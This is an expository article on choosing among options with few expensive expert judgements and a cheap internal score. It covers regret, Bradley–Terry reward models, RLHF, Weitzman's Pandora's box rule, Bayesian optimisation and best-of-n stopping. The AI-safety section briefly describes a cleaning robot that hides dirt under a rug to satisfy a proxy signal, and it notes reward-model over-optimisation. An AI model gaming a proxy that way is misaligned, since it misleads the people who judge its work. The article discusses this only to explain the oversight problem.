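# Learning from an expensive evaluator with few queries, guided by a cheap internal preference

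## The task: better choices from few expensive judgements

Learning from an expensive evaluator with few queries is a problem in machine learning and decision theory. An agent (a person, a program, or the people training a program) has a set of options and wants to choose a good one. The expensive evaluator is a judge whose verdicts count as correct for the task, but each verdict takes money, time or compute. A query is a request for a verdict, and a query budget limits the number of queries or the total resources they use. The agent also has an internal preference, its own score or ranking of the options, which it can consult without using the budget but which is sometimes wrong. The problem is how to use the budget so that the evaluator's few verdicts and the internal preference together lead to better choices than either would alone.

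The evaluator can be a simulation or a laboratory test rather than a person. In *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026), a theoretical paper on programs that propose new molecules, the scarce resources are docking runs (simulations of how a molecule binds to a protein), laboratory assays and syntheses.

Suppose an AI agent has drafted 100 plans for an experiment and scored each one itself. A human expert can judge how good a plan really is, but needs an hour per plan and has only ten hours, so at least 90 plans will go unread.

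These figures are close to real ones. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans, then had 25 machine-learning experts compare its plans with those of the same model before that training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, and each annotation took 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours. Because of the expense, they ran this study only once, at the end, and relied on a language model's grades until then. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work from 44 occupations, experts took more than an hour on average to make a single comparison.

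"Free" here means cheap enough to ignore. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of one preference judgement at $1 to more than $10 from a human and less than $0.01 from an AI model. At that price the agent can score all 100 plans for under a dollar, which is negligible next to the cost of an hour of the expert's time. The approximation gets worse when the two judges are closer in price, for instance when the expensive evaluator is a model only a few times larger than the agent. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) therefore counts the cost of the cheap rater too.

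### How far the free score tracks the expert

How many queries the agent can save depends on how closely its internal preference agrees with the evaluator. The usual measure of agreement is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. At 0, a high score from the agent doesn't predict a high score from the evaluator, and below 0, the agent tends to give high scores to what the evaluator scores low.

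Spearman's correlation uses only ranks. For example, suppose the agent ranks five plans 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the expert ranks the same plans 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. The ranks differ by 2, 0, 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 10, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 10)/(5 × 24) = 0.5. The agent's favourite is the expert's third choice, but both have the same three plans at the top. The agent's ranking is therefore poor for picking the best plan but decent for choosing which plans the expert should judge.

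Suppose the agreement over the 100 plans is also 0.5 and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. On the expert's scale, the best of the 100 plans lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a plan's score from the mean). The plan the agent ranks first lies on average only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. So an agent that never asks the expert gets about half of the possible improvement over a random pick, and the ten hours are meant to gain some of the other half.

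Measured agreement between AI and human graders varies a lot from task to task. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), two economics students re-marked 117 responses using the same rubrics as the AI grader, and their scores correlated with the grader's at above 0.9. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.54 between automated and human scores, with the automated judge 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so uniform leniency is harmless when the agent only has to pick the best plan, but it matters when the agent has to decide which plans reach a pass mark.

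The results are worse for research plans. Goel and colleagues compared the majority vote of three leading language models with the experts' consensus and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They consider the majority vote a noisy signal for any one plan but a useful one in aggregate.

The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with human experts 66% of the time, but the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from the experts themselves. A single verdict from an expensive evaluator is often noisy, even when the evaluator's considered opinion defines what is correct.

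### Four versions of the task

The measure of success depends on how the agent will use the verdicts. In the simplest case, it must choose one plan and run it, so only that plan's value matters. The standard measure is then regret, the value of the best plan minus the value of the chosen one. If the expert would give the best plan a 9 and the chosen plan a 7, the agent's regret is 2.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) calls this simple regret, to distinguish it from cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall at every step. If an agent runs plans worth 6, 9 and 7, and the best is worth 9, its cumulative regret is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. The "bandits" are slot machines, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a gambler who must repeatedly choose which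 one to play. In a trial on severely ill patients, every wrong treatment does harm, so the aim is to keep cumulative regret low. A cosmetics firm tests its creams before it sells any, so only the quality of the cream it finally sells matters. Similarly, only the expert's final choice from the pile of plans matters, because a bad plan takes the same hour to read as a good one.

Minimizing cumulative regret conflicts with minimizing simple regret. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the lower the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the higher the lower bound on its simple regret. A strategy that avoids poor options rarely tests them, so it gathers little evidence that they are poor. In long enough runs, testing every option equally leads to lower simple regret than strategies built for cumulative regret. But Bubeck and colleagues also found that those strategies can still do better with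 a small or moderate number of trials. Ten queries on 100 plans is a very short run, too short to test every plan even once.

Queries may also come in several kinds. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) covers the choice of one design under a fixed total budget, where each step is either a direct measurement or a comparison of two designs. It ranks queries by expected gain per unit of cost, because ranking them by gain minus cost can favour the wrong one. Suppose one query has a gain of 10 and a cost of 8, and another kind has a gain of 3 and a cost of 2. Subtraction favours the first (2 against 1), but a budget of 8 covers four queries of the second kind, which bring a total of 12 if their gains add up.

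Some tasks require more than finding the single best option. A laboratory with money for thirty experiments needs to know which thirty plans to fund, and a laboratory that intends to run every experiment may want all the plans ranked. Success is then measured by how many queries the agent needs to get the top thirty or the ranking right. If the number of queries is fixed, it is measured by how few plans the agent misplaces.

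The expert's verdicts can also serve as training data. Developers fit a proxy reward model to predict the expert's verdicts on plans the expert has never seen, then train the agent on those predictions. They measure success by how highly the expert rates the trained agent's later plans, relative to the number of verdicts used. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the starting point of the modern method, describes the goal as producing behaviour that the human prefers "while making as few queries as possible to the human".

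In the remaining version, the plans arrive one at a time, and for each the agent must either act on its own score or ask the evaluator. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* uses this set-up. Every item comes with a cheap rating, and expensive ratings can be bought item by item until the money runs out. The paper's goal is to estimate an average rating, but the decision whether to buy is of the same kind. For an agent that acts, a natural measure is cumulative regret plus a penalty for each question. If the penalty is 1, an agent that asks ten times and loses 6 through its unaided mistakes has a total of 16, which is better than the total of an agent that never asks and loses 30.

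### From comparisons to a reward model

People often find it easier to decide which of two plans is better than to put a number on either. To turn such comparisons into scores, developers need a model of how scores produce comparisons. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take as their starting point. Each option has a hidden score, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between the scores $a$ and $b$:

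$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, and comparisons among the 100 plans could never show that all 100 are bad. Some versions of the model multiply the gap by a number for the judge's reliability. With a gap of 1, a judge picks the better plan 88% of the time if that number is 2, but only 62% if it is 0.5.

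Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. As Lambert describes RLHF, developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate outputs, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to favour outputs that score well.

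Suppose that half of the agent's plans include a control group and half do not. The expert compares 20 pairs, one plan of each kind, and prefers the plan with the control group in 15. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is ln(15/5), about 1.1. Training then maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. According to Liu and colleagues' formula for the optimum, the trained agent includes a control group 75% of the time if the penalty weight is 1, and 90% of the time if it is 0.5. The expert spent 40 hours on the 20 pairs and does no more work during training, even if the reward model scores a million plans. Relying on the reward model risks over-optimisation, in which its score keeps rising while the expert's would fall.

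### How the problem entered AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts possible accidents with AI systems by where the design goes wrong. In some cases, the designer writes down the wrong objective. In others, the designer knows the right objective, or can at least check it, for example by asking a person, but lacks the resources to check often enough, and the system extrapolates badly from the few samples it gets. The paper calls this second problem scalable oversight.

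"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training run, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can satisfy that signal by sweeping the mess under a rug. The paper suggests combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy. As a framework, it proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts.

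Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, discussed the expense of feedback in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the reference site Arbital. People can label a collection of photographs once and train many models on it. Feedback on a system's own answers can't be reused this way, because training changes the answers the system gives, and the new answers need new scores.

Christiano listed three ways to reduce the human feedback needed. One is to train a second model to predict the human's ratings and use its predictions to train the first, with both processes running in parallel. He left open whether the second model should predict scores or comparisons, but he saw an advantage in comparisons, since scores need constant readjustment as the answers improve. Another is active learning, which directs human attention to the cases likely to be most informative. The third is semi-supervised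 learning, which combines the feedback with whatever labelled and unlabelled data the system already has. For the 100 plans, these methods mean modelling the expert's scores, deliberately choosing which ten plans the expert reads, and making some use of the ninety unread ones.

He wanted to make human interaction less expensive partly because he thought that training with more of it tends to be preferable for keeping AI systems under control. Lowering the expense makes such training more viable.

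### An expensive judge and an unable one

None of these methods helps if the evaluator cannot judge the output at all. The Future of Life Institute, in an account of Christiano's work, gives the example of a person who has not mastered chess, criticises a computer's move, and later realises that the computer was right. OpenAI acknowledges in *Learning from human preferences* that its algorithm performs only as well as the human's intuition about what correct behaviour looks like. More queries do not help if the expert systematically misjudges a certain kind of plan. Ten hours of reading would then repeat the same mistake several times, and an agent that defers to the expert may end up worse off than if it had used its own ranking.

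A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether more time or money would correct the verdict. If a week with the plan would correct it, the judge is merely expensive. The distinction isn't sharp, because few judges are the final authority. Goel and colleagues note that the ideal evaluation of a research plan is to carry it out and look at the results, and they used expert opinion because they couldn't do that. An expert who needs an hour per plan is expensive for the agent to consult, but is still a cheap proxy for the experiment.

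## Picking the best option from a list

The simplest way to combine the agent's own ranking with a few expert ratings is to make a shortlist. The agent ranks its 100 plans, the expert rates the top ten, and the agent runs the one with the highest rating.

### The arithmetic of a shortlist

Suppose that the agent's scores and the true values both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. A plan's true value V then depends on the agent's score S as follows:

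$$V = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is everything about the plan that the agent's score misses. It also follows a standard bell curve and is independent of S. At a correlation of 0.5, a plan with a score of 2 is worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

The best of all 100 plans is worth 2.51 on average. The agent's own top plan is worth ρ times that on average, which gives the earlier figure of 1.25 when the correlation ρ is 0.5. If the expert reads ten randomly chosen plans, the best of them is worth 1.54 on average.

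The ten plans on the shortlist have the highest of the 100 scores, averaging about 1.73, so their true values average 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.87. These values still vary almost as much as those of the whole list, with a standard deviation of 0.89, because the agent's score leaves much of the variation unexplained. The best of the ten lies about 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, at 0.87 + 1.54 × 0.89 = 2.24.

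| Policy | Expert hours | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the agent's top plan | 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| Expert reads 10 plans at random | 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Expert reads the agent's top 10 | 10 | 1.86 | 2.24 | 2.47 |
| Expert reads all 100 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

At a correlation of 0.5, having the expert read only the shortlist closes nearly four fifths of the gap between taking the agent's favourite unread and having the expert read every plan, in a tenth of the hours. Having the expert read ten random plans closes less than a quarter of that gap. At 0.2, the agent's favourite is a poor choice, but the agent's ranking still helps choose which plans the expert should read. Above about 0.61, the agent's favourite beats the best of ten random plans without any reading, and at 0.8 the shortlist is almost as good as reading everything.

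If the correlation is negative, the shortlist is worse than a random selection. At −0.5, its best plan is worth only about 0.5, far less than the best of ten random plans. It is therefore worth measuring the correlation on a small sample before relying on it. The calculation also assumes that the correlation is the same throughout the list, which may not hold if the agent produced its plans by optimising them against its own score.

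The value of extra reading falls quickly. At a correlation of 0.5, a shortlist of five gives 2.04, one of ten gives 2.24 and one of twenty gives 2.38, so the second five hours add 0.20 and the next ten add only 0.14. Whether those hours are worth spending depends on their price and on what the expert has already found.

### Weitzman's rule for what to query and when to stop

With a fixed shortlist, the expert's verdicts don't affect which plans are evaluated next or when to stop. If the first plan turns out to be superb, the expert still spends nine more hours on the others. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved the problem of jointly choosing the order and the stopping point, which economists call the Pandora's box problem. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) restates it in terms of an agent and a set of boxes.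 Each box holds a reward, and the agent knows the reward's probability distribution but not its value. Opening a box has a known cost and reveals the value. The agent may stop at any time and take the best reward from the boxes it has opened. Its aim is to get the highest average reward after subtracting all the opening costs.

The solution gives each option a single number, its reservation value. For an option with uncertain value X and query cost c, the reservation value z solves

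$$E[\max(X - z,\, 0)] = c$$

Suppose the agent has a guaranteed payoff of z. A query helps only if X exceeds z, and the left-hand side is the average amount by which X exceeds z, counting zero when it doesn't. When z is the reservation value, this average gain equals the cost of the query. The agent should be willing to query the option only if its guaranteed payoff is no higher than the reservation value.

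Under Weitzman's rule, the agent queries options in descending order of z. It stops when the best value found so far is at least as high as every remaining z.

In this example, three options each have a query cost of 0.1. Option A is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. Option B is worth 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Option C is equally likely to be worth anything between 0.4 and 0.6.

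| Option | Average value | Equation for z | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (1 − z)²/2 = 0.1 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 × (1 − z) = 0.1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 − z = 0.1 | 0.40 |

So the agent queries A first and stops if A is worth 0.5 or more. Otherwise it queries B, even though B's average value is less than half of C's. It queries C only if B is worthless and A is worth less than 0.4. This strategy earns an average of 0.489 after query costs. The best strategy that queries C before B earns 0.482. An agent that starts with C, because C has the same average as A and a safer range, earns 0.431. Always querying all three earns 0.401.

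An uncertain option such as B is worth querying early, because the agent can discard it if its value is low and still query C. Suppose A turned out to be worth 0.3. Querying B and then, if necessary, C gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.42. Querying C first gives about 0.405, because B is hardly worth a query once the agent knows C's value. An agent that looked only one query ahead would still choose C, which raises the payoff by 0.2 on average, for a net gain of 0.1, whereas B gains 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.04.

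### Why the rule is optimal

The proof replaces the original problem with one in which queries are free but no option is worth more than its own z. Each option's value in the new problem is the lower of X and z, called its capped value. By the definition of z, the part of X above z averages exactly c, the query cost.

An agent that always takes an option it finds to be worth more than z does equally well under both deals, because what it loses through the cap equals, on average, what it saves in fees. An agent that sometimes leaves such an option behind does worse under the real deal, because it has paid for a chance at the value above z and not collected it. So no strategy under the real deal can average more than the expected value of the highest capped value in the list.

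Weitzman's rule reaches that limit. Because the agent goes through the options in descending order of z, a verdict above an option's z is also above every remaining z, so the agent stops and takes that option. Whenever it stops, no unread option can have a capped value higher than the value it takes. In the example, the highest of the three capped values averages 0.489, matching the direct calculation. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *The Staged Pandora's Box* to prove a more general result, in which queries come in stages.

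For the 100 plans, suppose an hour of the expert's time costs the equivalent of 0.1 standard deviations of plan quality. At a correlation of 0.5, the rule gives a plan with score S a reservation value of 0.5S + 0.71. The 0.71 is the same for every plan, so the agent should query in the order of its own ranking, as with a shortlist. The rule improves on a shortlist by letting the agent stop early. The top plan has a reservation value of about 1.97 and the second about 1.79, so the agent stops after one hour if the expert rates the top plan above 1.79.

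On average the agent stops after about three and a half hours, with a plan worth about 2.05. A fixed shortlist needs five hours to do as well. After a deduction for reading time, the rule yields about 1.70, compared with 1.56 for the best fixed shortlist, which has four plans.

The agent's ranking is no longer the right order when the agent is more certain about some plans than others. If two plans have the same predicted value, the less certain one has the higher reservation value.

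Weitzman's rule assigns a cost to each query, whereas the expert in the running example has a limit of ten hours. Xie and colleagues prove that the rule remains optimal under a budget for average spending if the agent multiplies all the costs by a suitable number. A smaller budget requires a larger number, which makes the agent stop sooner. The proof doesn't cover a strict ten-hour limit, under which the agent can't offset a long search in one case with a short search in another.

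### Taking an option unread

Weitzman's theorem assumes that the agent must query an option before taking it. An agent with an internal preference usually doesn't have to, since it can run a plan that nobody has read.

Being able to take an option unread changes the example with A, B and C. The agent can take C unread and get 0.5 on average with no fee, which is better than the 0.489 from Weitzman's rule. It can raise this to 0.525 by querying A, keeping it if it is worth more than 0.5, and otherwise taking C unread. C's value lies in such a narrow range that querying it is rarely worth the fee.

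In general this version is much harder. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in reasonable time for every long list. They also gave an algorithm that can get as close to the optimal payoff as desired, though getting closer takes more computation. Before their work, the best guarantee was 80% of the optimal payoff.

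The best order can now depend on what the agent has already found. In a two-option example from *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (2026), a buyer queries one option and, if it is worth nothing, takes the other unseen for an average value of 0.5. If the first option is worth 1, taking the other unseen is pointless, and the buyer is back in Weitzman's original problem. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, showed that this dependence is limited, because there is always an optimal strategy that follows one fixed order and switches at most once to another.

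Simple strategies can still do well. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) studies committing policies, in which the agent decides beforehand which option it will take only unread, if at all. The agent treats that option as a sure payoff equal to its average, then follows Weitzman's rule. In the example above, committing to leave C unread gives the best strategy. For minimising a total cost instead of maximising a payoff, *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (2024) gives a randomised method whose cost is at most a third above the optimum.

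The option of taking a plan unread matters little when the list is long and the ranking is decent. After the expert has read the top ten of 100 plans at a correlation of 0.5, the best unread plan has a predicted value of about 0.6, and the chance that all ten read plans are worse than that is below one in ten thousand. The option matters when the list is short, queries are very expensive, or one plan is a safe fallback.

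### Skimming, stages and batches

An expert may skim a plan before spending an hour reading it, and a laboratory may run a small pilot before the full experiment. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, describes a version of the problem in which an option must pass through several stages of inspection before the agent can take it. A form of Weitzman's rule is still optimal. Each option has a reservation value at its current stage, and the agent always advances the option with the highest value.

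A low-cost first stage can move an option up the order. Suppose a skim of option B costs 0.02 and shows whether B is worth 1 or nothing, but the agent still needs a full reading, which costs 0.1, before it can use B. If the skim shows that B is worth 1, B's value net of the full reading is 0.9. The skim is worthwhile as long as 0.2 × (0.9 − z) is more than 0.02, so B's reservation value rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and B overtakes A. The skim adds to the total cost of using B, but it lets the agent skip the full reading in the four cases out of five where B is worthless.

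This works because the agent must skim before reading in full. Vu and colleagues note that if the agent can skip the skim, no ranking by a single number is optimal and the problem is again NP-hard. *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (2024) analyses this choice for options with uncertain prices, where a "peek" reveals the price but the agent must still pay the full opening cost before buying. It considers strategies in which the agent decides in advance which options to peek at before opening.

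Vu and colleagues also distinguish between intermediate results that only provide information and ones the agent can use. A half-trained machine-learning model may be good enough to use, while the score from a rough simulation isn't a usable design. If an intermediate result is usable, the agent can stop there, which raises the option's reservation value. They also find that it can be worthwhile to pause one option, try another and then return to the first.

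Sometimes the verdicts arrive together, as when an expert takes ten plans home for the weekend and the agent must choose all ten before hearing about any of them. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) studies this case, with a limit on batch size and a set-up cost for each batch. The agent then can't stop after a good first verdict. For the 100 plans, being able to stop early was the whole advantage of Weitzman's rule over a fixed shortlist.

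### When one verdict informs about other options

Weitzman's theorem also assumes that the options are independent. Plans for similar experiments are not, because if the expert finds a fatal flaw in one, the plans that use the same method probably share it. Vu and colleagues prove that in such cases no rule that treats each option separately can always be optimal. They construct two problems in which each option has the same costs and distribution in both, but the best first query differs because in one problem a query about one option also gives information about another.

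Bayesian optimisation is the standard approach when the options are related. A statistical model, called the surrogate, predicts the value of every option from the verdicts so far and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition rule then uses these predictions to choose the next query. After each verdict, the surrogate updates all its predictions and the cycle repeats.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the values of similar options as correlated. Suppose two plans have predicted values of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8. If the expert rates one of them at 1, the prediction for the other rises to 0.8 and its standard deviation falls to 0.6, even though the expert hasn't read it. The agent's internal preference can serve as the surrogate's starting prediction. The expert's ratings then correct it, including for whole families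 of plans that the agent overrates.

A common acquisition rule is to query the option with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best value so far. Expected improvement is the left-hand side of Weitzman's equation with the best value so far in place of z, and choosing by it is optimal if only one query remains. When queries differ in cost, practitioners often divide the expected improvement by the cost. This ratio was the right measure in the earlier fixed-budget example because the gains added up, but they don't add up when the agent keeps only the best option it finds. Eight cheap queries with an expected improvement of 0.1 each then bring less than 0.8 in total, and an agent that ranks queries by the ratio can spend its whole budget on cheap, unpromising options. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier work had shown that ranking by this ratio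 can be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy. They also point out that if all queries cost the same, the ratio leads to the same choices however high or low that cost is.

Their alternative computes Weitzman's reservation value for each option from the surrogate's current predictions, queries the option with the highest value, and recomputes after every verdict. This makes full use of the information past verdicts give about other options, but it chooses the next query without considering what that query would add to that information. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on the wider family of such rules, describes Bayesian optimisation with a cost per query as a Pandora's box problem with correlated boxes.

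The shortcut's loss depends on how much each verdict changes the agent's view of the other options. Vu and colleagues prove that if no query is expected to shift the values of the other options by more than ε in total, the loss is at most 2Hε, where H is the number of queries that could still be made. For 100 unread plans and an ε of 0.001, the bound is 0.2, so the guarantee is useful only when the plans have very little in common. They checked their results by exact calculation on small artificial problems, not on real searches.

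Xie and colleagues tested the shortcut in searches over many numerical settings at once. On random functions with 16 settings, it performed about as well as the best expected-improvement methods and clearly better than a more elaborate method that plans several queries ahead. It matched or beat the alternatives on a pest-control problem and on a controller for a simulated lunar lander, but did poorly on a robot-pushing task, where expected improvement was best. With 32 settings and equal costs, no method beat random search. The shortcut did best on moderately difficult problems, where many options are too far apart for a verdict on one to help much in predicting the others.

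Multi-fidelity optimisation extends this scheme to cheap approximate evaluations. The surrogate learns how the cheap test relates to the expensive one, and the acquisition rule determines which test to run on which option. As with cheap queries in general, an agent that maximises information per unit cost may keep choosing the cheap test, and if its model of how the two tests relate is wrong, the cheap results will mislead it. Whether the agent can use a cheap result also affects which option it should test first. Vu and colleagues give an example with two options whose values depend on a shared unknown. If the second option's intermediate result is unusable, the agent should always start with the first option. If it is usable, the best starting point switches between the two options three times as the probability of the shared unknown rises from 0 to 1.

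When the expert gives comparisons instead of scores, the surrogate infers hidden values from them, much as a reward model does, and the acquisition rule picks a pair of options to compare. If the surrogate is a Gaussian process, the computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network that estimates uncertainty only in its last layer. On a test function with ten settings, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network completed all 4,000. The comparisons were simulated, with only a few runs, and an agent with ten hours of an expert's time would not collect enough comparisons for the difference to matter.

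### When to stop a Bayesian search

Weitzman's stopping rule also carries over. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) stop the search when no remaining option's expected improvement exceeds the cost of querying it. They prove that, if the search also chooses its queries by reservation value or by improvement per unit of cost, the result is on average no worse than stopping after the first query, counting both the quality of the choice and the money spent. This guarantee is modest, but many common stopping rules fail to meet it in practice because they ignore cost and let the search run too long.

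The rule requires deciding how much improvement justifies a given amount of time. In the paper's example, someone willing to use 1,000 seconds of computing to raise a model's accuracy by 0.01 values each second at an accuracy gain of 0.00001. An agent consulting an expert must similarly decide how much better a plan has to be to justify another hour of consultation.

They compared the rule with six other stopping rules on 35 tasks of tuning a machine-learning system. It ranked among the top three on 21 to 28 of the tasks, depending on the price of computing and on how the search chose its queries. Simpler rules, such as stopping when the best result hasn't changed for five rounds, did better on two of three further tasks, which involved choosing the size of a neural network for recognising images. The rule is also limited when the budget is very small. A surrogate's predictions are unstable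 at first and can trigger a false stop, so the experiments didn't allow any rule to stop the search during the first 20 evaluations, which is twice as many as the expert with ten hours can give.

### Stopping best-of-n sampling from a language model

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Usually n is fixed in advance, so an easy question gets as many answers as a hard one. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each new answer as a box to open. The unopened boxes are indistinguishable, so they all have the same reservation value, z, and the only decision is when to stop. The best strategy is to keep generating answers until one scores above z.

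For example, suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and writing each answer subtracts 0.05 from the payoff. Then z is ln(1/0.05), about 3. One answer in twenty scores that high, so the model writes 20 answers on average.

Weitzman's last assumption fails in practice, because the distribution of scores is unknown and differs from question to question. Kalayci and colleagues' method estimates the distribution from the answers so far. After a minimum number of answers, it fits a curve to the scores above the median, computes a deliberately high estimate of z, and stops once the best score so far exceeds it. The high estimate makes the method less likely to stop too soon when it has seen few answers. Since reward models use different ranges of scores for different questions, the method measures each answer against an estimate of the score that only one answer in a hundred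 would reach.

The tests used 200 prompts, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For the stricter quality targets, the method reached the same average quality as fixed best-of-n with 15–35% fewer answers, and the reduction was larger for higher targets. When both methods used the same number of answers, it beat the fixed method in over 54% of comparisons for most of the numbers tested, a fairly small advantage.

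*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger savings with a method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve of unknown mean and spread. The method estimates both from three initial answers, updates the estimates after each further answer, and stops when the expected gain no longer justifies generating another. If the scores are close together, it stops early, since another answer is unlikely to be much better. The table gives the results on mathematics problems, where the fixed method always generates 32 answers.

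| Model | Accuracy with 1 answer | Accuracy with 32 answers | Accuracy with BEACON | BEACON's average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON generated between a sixth and half as many answers as a baseline that always generates 32, and its accuracy was 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points lower. Wan and colleagues describe this as maintaining quality, though accuracy fell for all three models. The savings also depend on the baseline. If most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, 32 is wasteful, and always generating eight would have saved 75% without a stopping rule.

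In both studies a reward model gives the verdicts, and most of the resources go to the computer time needed to generate and score answers. When the judge is a human expert, learning the distribution takes up a large share of the expert's time. BEACON's three opening samples would take three of the expert's ten hours. An agent with an internal preference can avoid much of this, because its scores already give a rough distribution for each plan before the expert has read anything. In the calculation for the 100 plans, that was enough to finish the search in three and a half hours on average, but only because the agent knew that its correlation with the expert was 0.5.

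## Finding a cut-off or a full order by successive approximation

When an agent is looking for a cut-off or a full ranking, one verdict from the expert can settle many options at once if the agent already knows something about their order.

Suppose the agent has 1,024 versions of an experiment that differ only in the dose of a drug. Version 1 has the lowest dose and is certainly safe, and the agent wants to find the highest dose that the expert would accept. It first asks about version 513. If the expert accepts it, every lower dose is acceptable too, so the cut-off lies in the upper 512 versions. Otherwise it lies in the lower 512. This method, called binary search, halves the range with each query, so one version remains after ten. No method can guarantee an answer in nine queries, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations and there are 1,024 possible cut-offs.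 Doubling the number of versions adds one query, so a million versions need 20.

Binary search works here because a higher dose is never safer than a lower one. The agent's ranking of its 100 plans isn't that reliable. Suppose the expert accepts any plan that is better than average, and the agent's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the expert's. The expert would then accept about 72% of the plans that the agent scores one standard deviation above the mean, and about 28% of those one standard deviation below. The verdicts don't change at a single point in the ranking, and one verdict that goes against the ranking can send the search into the wrong half. *Robust and adaptive search* (2017) studies lists that are only nearly sorted, such as files whose boxes got out of order during a move. It calculates how disordered a list can be before searching it is no faster than checking every item.

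### Starting from a predicted position

The agent may have a good guess at the cut-off. Suppose it predicts version 700 and the true cut-off is version 703. It asks about version 700, then about the versions 1, 2 and 4 above it. The expert accepts versions 700, 701 and 702 but rejects 704. The cut-off is now either 702 or 703, and a query about 703 settles it. The agent has used five queries instead of ten.

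This is doubling search. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020), in *Algorithms with Predictions*, compare it to looking for an Agatha Christie novel in a bookshop, where someone who knows the alphabet starts near the beginning of the shelf. They say the search takes at most about twice the base-2 logarithm of the prediction error in queries. Half of that bound covers the steps taken until one passes the cut-off, and the other half covers a binary search between the last two steps.

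With the steps above, an error of 15 places takes nine queries and an error of 100 takes 15. Binary search on a list of 1,024 takes about ten, so the prediction saves queries only if it is within about 15 places of the cut-off. With a very bad prediction, the search takes about 20 queries, twice as many as binary search. *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (2026) credits the method to Bentley and Yao (1976) and notes that it is never asymptotically worse than binary search. That comparison ignores constant factors, but a factor of two matters when each query takes an hour.

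Sometimes the agent has several guesses about the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is equally likely to be version 256 or version 768, depending on which of two theories about the drug is right. A doubling search that starts from either version needs about 20 queries half the time. It is much better to query version 500 first, which shows which theory is right, and then confirm the cut-off with two more queries. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz, Lavastida and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case to show that reducing a probability distribution to a single guess can discard most of its information.

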